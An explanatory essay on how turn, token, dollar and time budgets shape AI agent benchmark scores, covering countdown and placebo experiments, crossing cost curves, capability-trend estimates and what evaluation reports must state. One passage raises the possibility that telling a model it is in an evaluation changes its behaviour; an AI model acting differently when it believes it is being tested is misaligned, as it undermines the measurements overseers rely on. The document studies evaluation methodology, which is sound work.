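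### Damage that a cumulative curve leaves out

A cumulative success curve counts a run as a success from its first correct answer onwards, so it cannot show an agent later breaking its own work. Laguna ended with a correct patch on 48% of the Multilingual tasks. Since 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch lost it again, about 48 / 0.92 = 52% had one at some point, and a cumulative curve would end there, four points above the agent's final result.

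McFadyen and colleagues' curves credit submitted answers and not every intermediate patch, but a similar gap can appear when an agent submits several times. Take five invented runs:

| Submissions, in order | Any correct | First correct | Last correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | yes | yes | yes |
| wrong, right, right | yes | no | yes |
| right, wrong | yes | yes | no |
| wrong, right, wrong | yes | no | no |
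| wrong, wrong | no | no | no |

The cumulative curve rises from 40% to 80%, but the agent's last answers are correct only 40% of the time, the same as its first answers. Between first and last, the agent fixed one wrong answer and broke one correct answer, so the net repair is zero.

When McFadyen and colleagues rescored their no-feedback runs by the first or last submission, HealthBench scores dropped the most, because models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores held steady because models kept a correct answer once they had found it. This result must refer to scoring by the last submission, since SWE-Bench Pro agents gained 12.7 points by submitting again after the first. The paper doesn't give the size of the drops, so readers can't correct the published curves.

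If an agent finds a right answer and then loses it, it may still be possible to pick that answer out afterwards. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler method, going back to the last patch that had passed a self-test if no later change passed one. This gained at most 0.4 points with Qwen3.6-27B and 2.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

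Runs with feedback avoid the problem on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, because they end at the first correct submission. In effect, they have a perfect stopping rule for submitted answers, which a developer without the hidden tests doesn't have. This advantage matters less for the security benchmarks, where all the runs had feedback, because an attacker who has reached the protected data can usually tell that the attack has worked.

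## What fixed and announced limits do to an agent

Agents often misjudge when to stop, so an evaluator paying for the runs may prefer a low limit to an open-ended run. How much a low limit reduces the score depends partly on whether the agent knows about it. In the price example, an unannounced limit of four turns stops the agent before it can submit. If the agent knows it has four turns, it can skip the test and submit on the fourth.

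A fixed, announced limit can change an agent's score in three ways. It cuts off whatever the agent would have done later. Knowing about the limit may also lead the agent to plan differently. Finally, the announcement adds text to the prompt, and extra text can change what a model does even if it is unrelated to limits. Comparing agents that know their limit with agents that don't measures the last two effects together.

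### Counting down the turns

Without a turn limit, Gao and Peng's agents solved 75 of the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, 63 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62 with GPT 4.1. The researchers then reran the tasks with a turn cap. After every tool result, the scaffold showed the agent how many turns it had left.

Each model had three caps, set at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the number of turns it took in its uncapped runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

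| Model | Cap in turns (rounded) | With countdown | Without countdown (calculated) | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44 | 60 | 24 | 75 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52 | 63 | 46 | 75 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64 | 71 | 63 | 75 |
| GPT 4.1 | 39 | 49 | 24 | 62 |
| GPT 4.1 | 50 | 57 | 40 | 62 |
| GPT 4.1 | 66 | 57 | 54 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 26 | 20 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 52 | 39 | 63 |
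| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 65 | 54 | 63 |

Gao and Peng calculated the figures without a countdown from the existing uncapped runs, counting a solved task as a failure if the agent had needed more turns than the cap allows. This assumes that the cap would not have changed how the agent worked, which is reasonable because the agent would not have known about it. They counted unfinished runs as empty answers, whatever code the agent had already written.

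The calculated scores also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the caps. Only 27 of Claude's uncapped runs ended within 44 turns, so its score at that cap could not exceed 27%. It solved 24 of those 27 tasks.

With the countdown, Claude submitted a patch for 84 tasks within the same 44 turns, and 60 of those patches (71%) were correct, close to the 75% it managed with no limit. Claude could evidently do most of this work in fewer turns than it normally took.

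Gemini gained much less from the countdown at its lowest cap, 19 turns, where it still submitted nothing for 63 of the 100 tasks. Gao and Peng conclude that its performance collapses under extreme pressure, whereas the other two models decline gradually. But Gemini's lowest cap was less than half of Claude's. With about 45 turns and a countdown, Gemini solved 65 tasks, five more than Claude solved with 44 turns.

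Retries might exaggerate the benefit of the countdown. According to the paper, an agent gets up to three attempts to produce a patch. Three attempts at each of the 63 tasks that Gemini left without a patch would take about 3,600 turns, but the reported total for all 100 tasks is 1,749. Either the capped agents had one attempt per task, or the totals leave out the retries. If there were retries, the countdown runs had extra chances that the calculated scores do not account for.

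Capping turns at the 75th percentile cut the bill by 24% for Claude, 38% for GPT 4.1 and 68% for Gemini. Gemini's bill fell by much more than its number of turns, which dropped 28%, because the cap removed its longest runs, in which every new turn resends a very long transcript. The researchers had turned off prompt caching, so the savings would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

### Did the cap make Gemini better?

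Gemini scored 63% without a limit and 65% with the highest cap. Gao and Peng report this as an increase of over 3%, which is the relative change. They suggest that "a moderate sense of urgency" can lead a model to better solutions.

The difference is two tasks in 100, with one capped and one uncapped run per task. If the two runs had different results on 20 tasks, the capped runs would have succeeded on 11 of them and the uncapped runs on 9. A fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 20 tosses about 41% of the time.

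Repeated runs can differ by much more than that. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports tests of the model nemotron-3-ultra on 30 problems under several limits. With a limit of 50 steps, it solved 21 problems in the first run and 27 in each of two repeats. An evaluator who had only the first run would have concluded that almost any other limit, lower or higher, was an improvement. (The repeats ran on a different computer cluster, which may explain part of the difference.)

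Gao and Peng use a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, to show how a cap could help. The capped agent found the cause, added a single check and submitted after 35 turns. The uncapped agent misread an error message and rewrote the wrong code for dozens of turns. It then had to repair errors it had introduced, and its final patch after 82 turns was wrong.

The researchers then ran this task ten more times with the cap and ten more times without it. The capped agent solved it eight times and the uncapped agent four times. If the cap made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 17% of the time. The researchers had also chosen this task because the capped run had succeeded and the uncapped run had failed. A task with the opposite results would have suggested that the cap hurts performance.

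The cap may well have helped on this bug. For Gemini as a whole, the evidence supports only the claim that a cap of about 45 turns with a countdown cut costs by two thirds without a detectable loss.

### Extra turns on demand

Gao and Peng also tested a limit that can be extended once. The agent starts with a low cap and a countdown. If it runs out of turns before submitting, the scaffold adds more and shows the agent how many. Claude, for example, started with 44 turns and got another 8 if it needed them.

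Each row of the table compares two groups of agents with the same maximum number of turns. One group had the full number from the start, and the other could reach it only through the extension.

| Model | Maximum turns (rounded) | Solved, full limit from start | Solved, with extension | Change in turns used | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52 | 63% | 64% | −8% | −16% |
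| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 52% | 55% | −11% | −6% |
| GPT 4.1 | 50 | 57% | 57% | −14% | −24% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64 | 71% | 70% | −9% | −13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 65% | 64% | −15% | −24% |
| GPT 4.1 | 66 | 57% | 59% | −13% | −12% |

The extension cut costs by 6 to 24%. Across all six comparisons, agents solved about as many tasks with the extension (369 of 600) as without it (365).

The saving must come from agents that finish sooner because the countdown starts from a lower number. If agents behaved the same way under both schemes, the costs would be the same, because unused turns add no cost. Gao and Peng's explanation, that a high fixed limit wastes turns on easy tasks, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

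The extension scheme is therefore better evidence for the effect of an announced limit than the comparison with the calculated scores. Both groups were actually run, with the same true maximum and a countdown at every turn, and the main difference was the number in the message. Turn use fell in all six comparisons, but there was only one run per task, and an agent that had learned to expect the extension might not hurry.

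The second case study, a bug in the web framework Django, is weak evidence that giving the turns in stages also improves results. Claude produced no patch when given 64 turns from the start, but solved the bug when given 52 turns and then a 12-turn extension. In ten more runs of each setup, it succeeded twice with the fixed limit and four times with the extension.

### A placebo for the prompt

None of these experiments shows how an irrelevant sentence would have affected the agents. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) gave some agents such a sentence as a placebo. Their 5,835 runs used two small open models on short repair tasks, and nearly all the results come from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder.

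In the main experiment, the agent had to repair one function in each of 136 Python programs. On each turn it wrote a complete new version, and the scaffold reported how many hidden tests the program passed. The medium cap was about 1,500 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts. The placebo sentence said that the task was one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations. The true sentence gave the total budget in tokens and said that both input and output counted towards it.

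| Cap | Added sentence | Runs that succeeded | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| none | states the medium budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| medium | none | 53.5% | 630 |
| medium | irrelevant | 60.7% | 602 |
| medium | states the medium budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Cutting the runs off without warning lowered the success rate by 20.0 points (95% interval 15.4 to 25.0). The true loss may be larger, since a quarter of the uncapped runs hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. The cutoff also reduced the tokens used per success from 13,720 to 1,179.

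An evaluator without the placebo would have seen the success rate rise from 53.5% to 57.9% when the agent learned its budget, and would probably have concluded that disclosure helps. The placebo splits this gain of 4.4 points into two parts:

effect of the budget sentence = effect of any sentence + effect of its content

4.4 = 7.2 − 2.8.

The irrelevant sentence raised the score by 7.2 points. Replacing it with the true budget lowered the score by 2.8 points, with an interval from a 6.2-point loss to a 0.7-point gain. The budget information may have hurt slightly or had no effect, but it is unlikely to have helped by more than a point.

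When the cap allowed about one attempt, agents told their budget scored 4.2 points lower than agents given the placebo. Three other wordings also failed to help, including an instruction to plan the work and stay within the budget. Agents scored 58.0% with a token countdown on every turn and 58.7% with an irrelevant line in its place. With only 138 runs of each, that comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

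Nabi and colleagues tried only one placebo in the system prompt, and it is not perfectly neutral. It tells the model that it is in an evaluation, which may change how the model behaves. If it does, a more neutral sentence might raise the score by less than 7.2 points, and the budget information might look slightly useful. They propose testing many irrelevant sentences of different lengths and topics next.

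### Why the studies seem to disagree

Gao and Peng's countdown raised Claude's score by 36 points at the lowest cap, but in Nabi and colleagues' experiment, stating the true budget did no better than adding an irrelevant sentence. A study that ran agents under a silent cap, instead of reanalyzing old runs, also found a large gain, so the reanalysis is not the main reason the results disagree.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 3 Flash on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent. With an unannounced cap of 50 tool calls, it solved 36.8%. When the scaffold displayed the used and remaining calls after each result, it solved 55.4%. With a cap of 70, it solved 63.0% without the display and 70.0% with it. At the lower cap, runs with and without the display both averaged about 46 calls and cost nearly the same, so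 the display seems to have led the agent to use its calls better instead of making fewer.

Much of the disagreement may come from how agents submit their work. In Gao and Peng's study, an agent that doesn't submit in time gets no credit, so a countdown can earn credit for a nearly finished patch by prompting the agent to submit it. In Nabi and colleagues' study, the scaffold tests each version as the agent writes it, so there is no separate submission for a warning to prompt.

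Ma and colleagues ran into the same problem in their code-reuse study. They had mini-SWE-agent report the number of commands used so far after each command, because without this counter agents tended to spend all 120 commands exploring and submit nothing. They don't give figures, so this is a practical observation and not a test of the counter. Their scaffold scores whatever file exists when the agent stops, so the agents that submitted nothing had probably not even written the file.

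Getting an agent to submit helps only if it has a working solution. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) paired coding agents with a second model that commented on their work every 5 or 10 steps. After step 100 of 150, the agent also saw the number of steps remaining and a recommendation to submit as soon as possible. With an untrained 4-billion-parameter model giving the comments, GPT-OSS-20B's submission rate rose from 58.4% to 98.8% of runs, but the share of tasks it solved rose only from 3.0% to 6.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B submitted slightly more often, but the share of tasks it solved fell from 20.4% to 16.8%.

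These results combine the step alert with the other model's comments, so they can't show what the alert did alone. They suggest that a countdown helps most when the agent could have finished in time. With 44 turns, Claude made 57 extra submissions and gained 36 successes from them. GPT-OSS-20B made about 40 extra submissions per 100 tasks and gained fewer than four successes.

The length of the task also affects how much an agent can plan around a limit. An agent working in a large repository can decide to read fewer files, write a smaller test or skip a final review, but one with room for only two attempts at a single function has little to plan, even if it knows its budget. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, even a perfect planner could hardly have done more than write its best version on the first attempt.

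Turns may also be easier for an agent to manage than tokens. An agent with one turn left can take exactly one more action, but one with 600 tokens left has to guess whether its next reply will fit. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models are bad at such forecasts. They recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run, stopping at every turn to ask the model how much more of its budget it would need. Three of the four settings had token budgets, and in the fourth the models had to manage a warehouse's money, time and space.

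In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the model underestimated its remaining use more often than it overestimated it. On successful SWE-bench runs, the range given by the most accurate model, GPT-5.2 Instant, contained the true remaining use only 44% of the time. Lin and colleagues had told the models how much they had already used, so the difficulty was predicting the rest. This is consistent with Nabi and colleagues' finding that a token countdown did not help their agents.

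The models also differ. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash may be better at adjusting their plans than a compressed 30-billion-parameter model on an ordinary server. Gemini 2.5 Pro's small gain at 19 turns suggests that a stronger model doesn't always benefit. Nabi and colleagues also tried a 4-billion-parameter model, but it solved nothing under any cap, so its results can't show whether weaker models benefit less from knowing their limit.

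The other studies had no placebo, so the effect of adding any line, even an irrelevant one, could explain some of their gains, but probably not the largest. If an irrelevant line added 7 points in Gao and Peng's setting too, Claude's 36-point gain would shrink to 29, and GPT 4.1's 3-point gain at its highest cap could disappear. Liu and colleagues add both a counter and advice about using the budget, so part of their 18.6-point gain could come from the advice.

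### An experiment that would decide it

An experiment that combined the strengths of these studies would use repository tasks and give every agent the same turn cap. After each tool result, one group would see the number of turns left, another an irrelevant line of similar length, and a third nothing. Researchers would run each task several times and test at least one strong model and one weak one.

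They should also score every run twice, once counting only what the agent submitted and once testing the files as they stood when the run ended. If the countdown does better than the irrelevant line only under the first rule, its benefit comes from getting agents to submit, and a scaffold could achieve the same by submitting the current files automatically at the cap. If the countdown does better under both rules, agents are probably using it to plan their work. Adding a group with a token countdown would show whether the unit matters.

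Nabi and colleagues planned to test a leading model on repository tasks but couldn't pay for it. Their proposed follow-up uses 40 to 60 such tasks with at least four runs each. If results vary as much as in their main experiment, 50 tasks would measure a difference to within about 6 points. That many tasks would be enough to confirm or rule out a gain like the 18.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, but too few to detect a gain of 3 or 4 points.

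### When the announced limit is generous

An announced limit can also make an agent work longer. Liu and colleagues tested web-search agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions that need persistent searching. Without a budget display, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit from 30 calls per tool to 100 increased its average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. Most runs ended before the limit because the agent settled on an answer or gave up.

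Liu and colleagues found that displaying the remaining budget raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine comparisons, which covered three models on three sets of search questions. With the display, Gemini's accuracy kept rising at budgets beyond the point where it levelled off without the display. Chance is unlikely to explain gains in all nine comparisons, but each gain is smaller than the 7.2 points that an irrelevant sentence added to the repair agents' score, and Liu's study had no placebo. Tan and colleagues asked for 180 attempts and found that a large allowance doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it.

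### Low-budget scores cannot come from long runs alone

A cumulative success curve can replace runs at a lower limit only if the agent wouldn't know about that limit. A company that cuts its agents off without warning can therefore use old runs to estimate how much the cutoff lowers their success rate, provided it scores those runs by the same rule.

Cutting off uncapped runs at a turn limit is not a reliable way to estimate how an agent would score if it knew the limit and adapted to it. Claude's uncapped runs scored 24% when cut off at 44 turns, but Claude scored 60% when it knew it had 44 turns. Its uncapped score was 75%, so removing the known limit adds 15 points. Using the truncated score would overstate this gain as 51 points.

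In all nine of Gao and Peng's comparisons, the score calculated by cutting off uncapped runs at the limit was lower than the score with a countdown, by 3 to 36 points. Claude's gap shrank from 36 points at 44 turns to 8 at 64, and in Liu and colleagues' test the gap fell from 18.6 points at 50 calls to 7.0 at 70. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with its smallest gap at the lowest limit. But when the limit is high enough for nearly all runs to finish, cutting them off hardly changes the result, so the error should mostly affect scores at low limits.

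A cumulative curve can also be too high at the same budgets, because it counts correct answers that the agent later replaces. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do in 50 turns has to run it with a 50-turn limit and give it the same information about the limit that it would have in actual use.

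## Comparing models whose runs differ in length

Turn limits hide ability and change how agents work, but they also make scores easier to compare. If two models run without a limit and one scores higher, the difference may only be that it ran longer.

### The case for a common cap

Suppose a model solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks within 0.5 million tokens and 52% within 10 million. A reader who saw only the two scores, 22 points apart, could think they came from two different models, one much better than the other.

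*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates agents in Elo points, the system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The simplest way to use a larger token budget is to make more independent attempts and keep the best. If one agent makes ten times as many attempts as another, and all the attempts are equally good on average, the best one comes from the first agent ten times out of eleven. Using ten times the tokens therefore adds 400 points without any improvement in the model, provided that something can pick out the best attempt. The paper tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems improved across that whole range, although the gains eventually slowed.

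Developers have a reason to exploit this, because high scores attract customers, and without a cap the developer with the most money can keep going for longest. In an early example that METR quotes from Kapoor and colleagues, AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

Setting the same cap for every agent limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. With a cap of 50 million tokens, one agent might stop after 1 million and another after 40 million. When agents decide to stop can affect which model ranks first. On PaperBench, o1 overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet when agents could no longer finish early, though their prompts had also changed.

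### When the curves cross

A common cap also gives a ranking for that cap only. The table shows the success rates of two invented models.

| Budget (tokens) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 million | 40% | 25% |
| 2 million | 46% | 35% |
| 5 million | 50% | 48% |
| 10 million | 52% | 58% |
| 50 million | 53% | 72% |

With 2 million tokens each, A leads by 11 points. The curves cross somewhere above 5 million, and with 50 million each, B leads by 19. Both rankings are correct for their budgets, so someone who wants cheap routine fixes should choose A, and someone assessing what a well-funded attacker could do should worry more about B. But if the evaluator gives A 50 million tokens and B only 2 million, A appears to lead by 18 points, almost the reverse of the result when both get 50 million.

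Equal budgets aren't always the most useful comparison, either. METR describes a metric that evaluates each model at the budget where it is worth most to the user. This comparison is fair even though the runs differ in length, because it accounts for what each run costs. Suppose tokens cost $1 per million, every run uses its full budget, and a success is worth $10. A does best with 1 million tokens, where its average net gain is $3 ($4 from successes minus $1 for tokens), while B's net gain is never more than $1.50. If a success is worth $500, A's best budget is 10 million tokens, with a net gain of $250, and B's is 50 million, with a net gain of $310.

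Measured curves also cross. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models at seven caps, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The models gave single answers instead of working as agents. On school mathematics problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B led at 256 tokens with 62.4%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with 48.6%. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS led with 92.3%, and Llama was no longer in the top two.

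Some of these reversals arise because an unfinished answer counts as wrong, which penalises models that reason at length before answering. On competition mathematics at the highest cap, GPT-OSS came first over all questions, but Alibaba's Qwen3 32B came first on those that all four models had finished. A user who can't wait for long answers needs the ranking over all questions. The ranking over questions that all four finished better reflects the quality of the reasoning, but it leaves out those that took any of the models too long.

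Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that, even among finished answers, models got between 3% and 19% of questions right at one cap and wrong at a higher one. They call this overthinking, but variation between supposedly identical runs seems a better explanation. The cap only cuts off the text, and they chose settings meant to produce the same answer every time, so a higher cap shouldn't change an answer that was already complete. Such variation could also reorder models with similar scores.

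The evidence for agents is less detailed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord points to a METR graph in which OpenAI's o1 does better at small token budgets than its successors o3 and GPT-5. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well agents judge scientific ideas, used caps of 15, 30 and 50 messages. Claude models gained most from the higher caps, Gemini models started strongly but gained less, and GPT models levelled off earlier, so the gaps between companies' models depended on the cap.

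The turn limit can also change the measured gaps between model generations. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving, so a low cap would have hidden part of that progress.

### Equal turns, tokens, dollars or hours

An evaluator who wants to match budgets has to choose a unit, and that choice can also decide which model wins. Suppose two more invented models can both complete a task, with these requirements:

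| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 50 | 100 |
| Tokens | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
| Cost | $5 | $9 |
| Time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |

Only C finishes if the cap is 60 turns or $6, and only D finishes if it is 2 million tokens or 20 minutes. A cap in any one of these units limits that quantity but lets the others vary.

| Equal limit on | What it fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
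| Turns | number of times the agent can act | length of replies, model calls per action, tokens, cost |
| Tokens | amount of text processed | price, model size, mix of input and output, amount of text per token |
| Dollars | the user's bill | work per dollar, which depends on prices, discounts and caching |
| Hours | how long the user waits | speed of the provider, number of parallel calls, cost |

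Turns are the weakest measure of effort because the number of tokens per turn can vary widely. In McFadyen and colleagues' conversions for SWE-Bench Pro, five times as many turns corresponded to about 34 times as many tokens.

Tokens are a better unit of comparison, but a token from a large model costs more to produce than one from a small model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Token use fell by a factor of almost nine, but the cost fell by a factor of only about three because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

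Most users care mainly about dollars, but prices reflect business decisions as well as computing costs. If a company halves its price, its model gets twice as many tokens under the same dollar cap, even though the model hasn't improved. Time limits have a similar problem. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the AI industry, reports that OpenAI sells a priority service for GPT-5.5 at 2.5 times the standard rate. If priority calls return faster, an evaluator who pays for them can fit more turns into an hour.

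No single unit suits every purpose, so an evaluator can report several. Scaffolds can log turns, tokens, cost and time for every run, which lets readers compare the models in whichever unit matters to them.

### Brown's case for curves

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on three coding evaluations while using fewer tokens. Longer runs can't explain the gain if length is measured in tokens, but they might if it is measured in another unit.

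The result is less clear in dollars. SemiAnalysis puts GPT-5.5's price at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4. If the mix of input and output tokens is the same, GPT-5.5 is cheaper per task only when it uses less than half as many tokens. With 40% fewer tokens, it would cost 20% more. Because each dollar buys half as many GPT-5.5 tokens, the model could lead at every token budget and still trail at some dollar budgets.

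Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that performance increasingly depends on the compute used during a task, as models reason for longer and scaffolds or teams of agents add more compute. He concludes that single-number benchmarks hide both what models can do and trends that matter for safety, and he proposes reporting performance against compute. He also wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks, their rules for handling dangerous abilities, to account for realistic high-compute use.

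Brown works at OpenAI, which sells access to its models by the token and benefits if customers believe that more tokens bring better results. But his proposal would also reveal how much OpenAI had to spend to get its best scores. McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI, which doesn't sell tokens, recommend much the same. They add that comparisons between model generations should use matched budgets over a large shared range.

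Curves make it easy to compare two models at any budget that both curves cover. Their weakness, described in the last section, is that the low-budget end comes from agents that weren't told they would run out of budget. Many older scores also come without a curve, and evaluators can't produce one once a company has withdrawn the model. For those scores, readers need at least a clearly stated budget.

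### How the budget changes a trend

The budget can also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. In UK AISI's data on security puzzles, the larger budget raised the strongest models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the fitted trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

If extra tokens had multiplied every model's horizon by seven, the trend line on a logarithmic graph would have moved up without getting steeper. It gets steeper only if newer models gain by a larger factor than older ones. If horizons double every 4 months at the lower budget, a trend 60% steeper doubles them every 4 / 1.6 = 2.5 months. Over a year, horizons grow about 28-fold at the larger budget and 8-fold at the lower one, so the factor gained from the larger budget must grow about 3.5-fold.

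A forecast based on the lower budget could therefore predict much slower progress than someone using the higher budget would see. The difference between the two trends is uncertain because it comes from models released in a single year.

The 14-hour estimate needs particular caution. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the models attempted nothing that long. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. The fitting method also penalises extreme values, which may have affected the estimate when models solved nearly every task.

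Despite these findings, UK AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for its regular series of time horizons. It gives two reasons:

- A constant cap makes results comparable over time, including with models it tested earlier.
- The cap keeps the horizons measurable. If a model's success rate never drops to 80%, even on the longest tasks, the data can't show where its horizon lies.

UK AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. Using it is reasonable for a series meant to track change, as long as nobody treats the horizons as the most the models could achieve. But the cap no longer fully solves the measurement problem, since even with it, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. Longer tasks would help more than a lower cap, which would create failures without showing how the models handle longer work.

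Under a constant cap, greater efficiency can also raise a model's horizon, because the model finishes more tasks within the cap even if it has gained no new abilities. McFadyen and colleagues found clear gains in efficiency on these security puzzles, so part of the capped trend probably reflects models using fewer tokens per solution. But efficiency can't explain all of the progress, because the trend is steeper at 50 million tokens, where efficiency matters less.

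In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that capped horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. However, METR aimed to give models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. Because the two series differ in their tasks and budgets, their agreement is weaker evidence of a common rate of progress than it looks.

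### Do longer horizons only reflect more spending?

If agents complete longer tasks partly because evaluators spend more on them, the trend may have to slow when the cost becomes too high. Ord tests this by calculating an hourly cost for AI work, which is the cost of running a model on a task divided by the time the task takes a person. In METR's data, human work costs about $120 an hour.

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
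|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its cheapest | $13 where its curve flattens |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its cheapest | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |

Running GPT-5 costs about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a 2-hour one, so the cost rises roughly 25-fold while the task length less than triples. Running o3 costs about $525 on a task that a person would do for $180, and it fails half the time.

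Each model's hourly cost falls as long as its horizon grows faster than spending, then rises. Ord compares models where their hourly cost is lowest, and again where the horizon has nearly stopped growing, which he defines as the point where 10% more spending lengthens it by only 1%. At both points, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He considers this moderate evidence that the horizon trend depends partly on rising spending that can't continue, and he expects practical use to lag further and further behind the trend.

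The evidence comes from one METR chart covering a few models, and Ord suspects that its prices for OpenAI's models may be too high. Some models gave no answer until the end of the run, which hides their earlier progress. METR drew the curves by cutting off long runs, so agents told they had a small budget might have reached the same horizons at lower cost.

Redwood Research disagrees with Ord about what rising costs mean. Since people also charge more for longer tasks, it looks at an agent's cost as a share of the human cost:

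cost of a task = share of human cost × human hourly wage × task length in hours.

Dividing both sides by the length gives

hourly cost = share of human cost × human hourly wage.

Ord's hourly cost and Redwood's share of human cost are therefore the same measure, apart from the wage. Ord and Redwood disagree about how it has changed from one generation of models to the next.

Suppose an older model does one-hour tasks for $6, or 5% of the human cost. If a newer model does four-hour tasks for $24, it still costs 5% as much as a human, but if it needs $240, it costs 50% as much. Another tenfold increase in that share would make the model five times as expensive as a human, so this kind of progress can't continue for long.

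Redwood suspects that the share stayed about the same in 2025, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A commenter on the post suggests testing this by comparing how quickly costs and horizons double. The share stays constant if both double every four months. But if costs double every three months instead, they grow 16-fold in a year while horizons grow 8-fold, so the share doubles.

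Epoch AI responds to Ord by asking how long high costs last. The models Ord examined were all among the best available when they came out, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, o3's cost of $350 an hour would drop below the human rate of $120 within about six to eight months. Epoch cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models behind some of this fall.

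This reply is compatible with Ord's argument, since he also expects people to wait for costs to come down. It suggests that the wait may be short, but it doesn't show that models can set new records without using a rising share of human cost. To settle that, evaluators would need to measure successive models at the same fraction of human cost, with agents that know their budget. Redwood is right about the main cause of progress if horizons at 5% of human cost rise as quickly as the headline trend, and Ord is right if they rise much more slowly.

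### Comparing agents with people

Comparisons with people raise the same problem, because people also do better with more time. METR believes that agents' scores flatten sooner than people's on most current tasks, so agents tend to do better than people when both have a small budget and worse when both have a large one. A claim that an agent outperforms experts therefore means little without the budgets given to the agent and the experts.

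METR (2026), in *Expenditure Horizon*, turns this into a measure of ability. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross. Below that budget, an agent is better value than a person, and above it, a person is better value. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls this estimate very uncertain.

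According to The Decoder, a technology news site, six AI models then worked on the same problem with up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A horizon of $3,300 means the model matched what a person could do in about 22 hours, if the person's only cost is labour. A horizon of $0 means it was better to spend the money on a person at any budget. The measure has no finite value for an agent that outperforms a person at every budget, and it is unstable when the agent's and the person's curves are almost parallel.

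METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how their work will be scored. It also recommends counting every cost, including any computing needed for experiments. Otherwise, a person who plans for a week of work may be compared with an agent that hasn't been told when its run will end, or an agent may look cheap because its reported cost leaves out hours of model training.

Human times can also be misleading, especially if they include only people who finished. Suppose four experts try a task. Two finish, after two and four hours, and two give up after eight. The finishers average three hours, but a randomly chosen expert needs four hours for a 50% chance of success, which is how Redwood defines the task's length. Leaving out the people who gave up makes the task look shorter and an agent that completes it look less capable than it is.

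### What a report must state

Two scores are comparable only if a reader can tell what each model had to work with. A report should therefore state:

- **The model and its settings.** This includes the exact version and the reasoning level. UK AISI received two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of its simulated network attacks.
- **The tasks.** McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each of their main benchmarks, and they warn against comparing their scores directly with published ones.
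- **The limit.** The report should give its unit, whether it counts cached tokens and helper models, and whether the agent knew about it.
- **The spending.** Readers need the typical number of turns and tokens, the cost, the time, and the share of runs that reached the limit. Dollar figures need a date and a price list.
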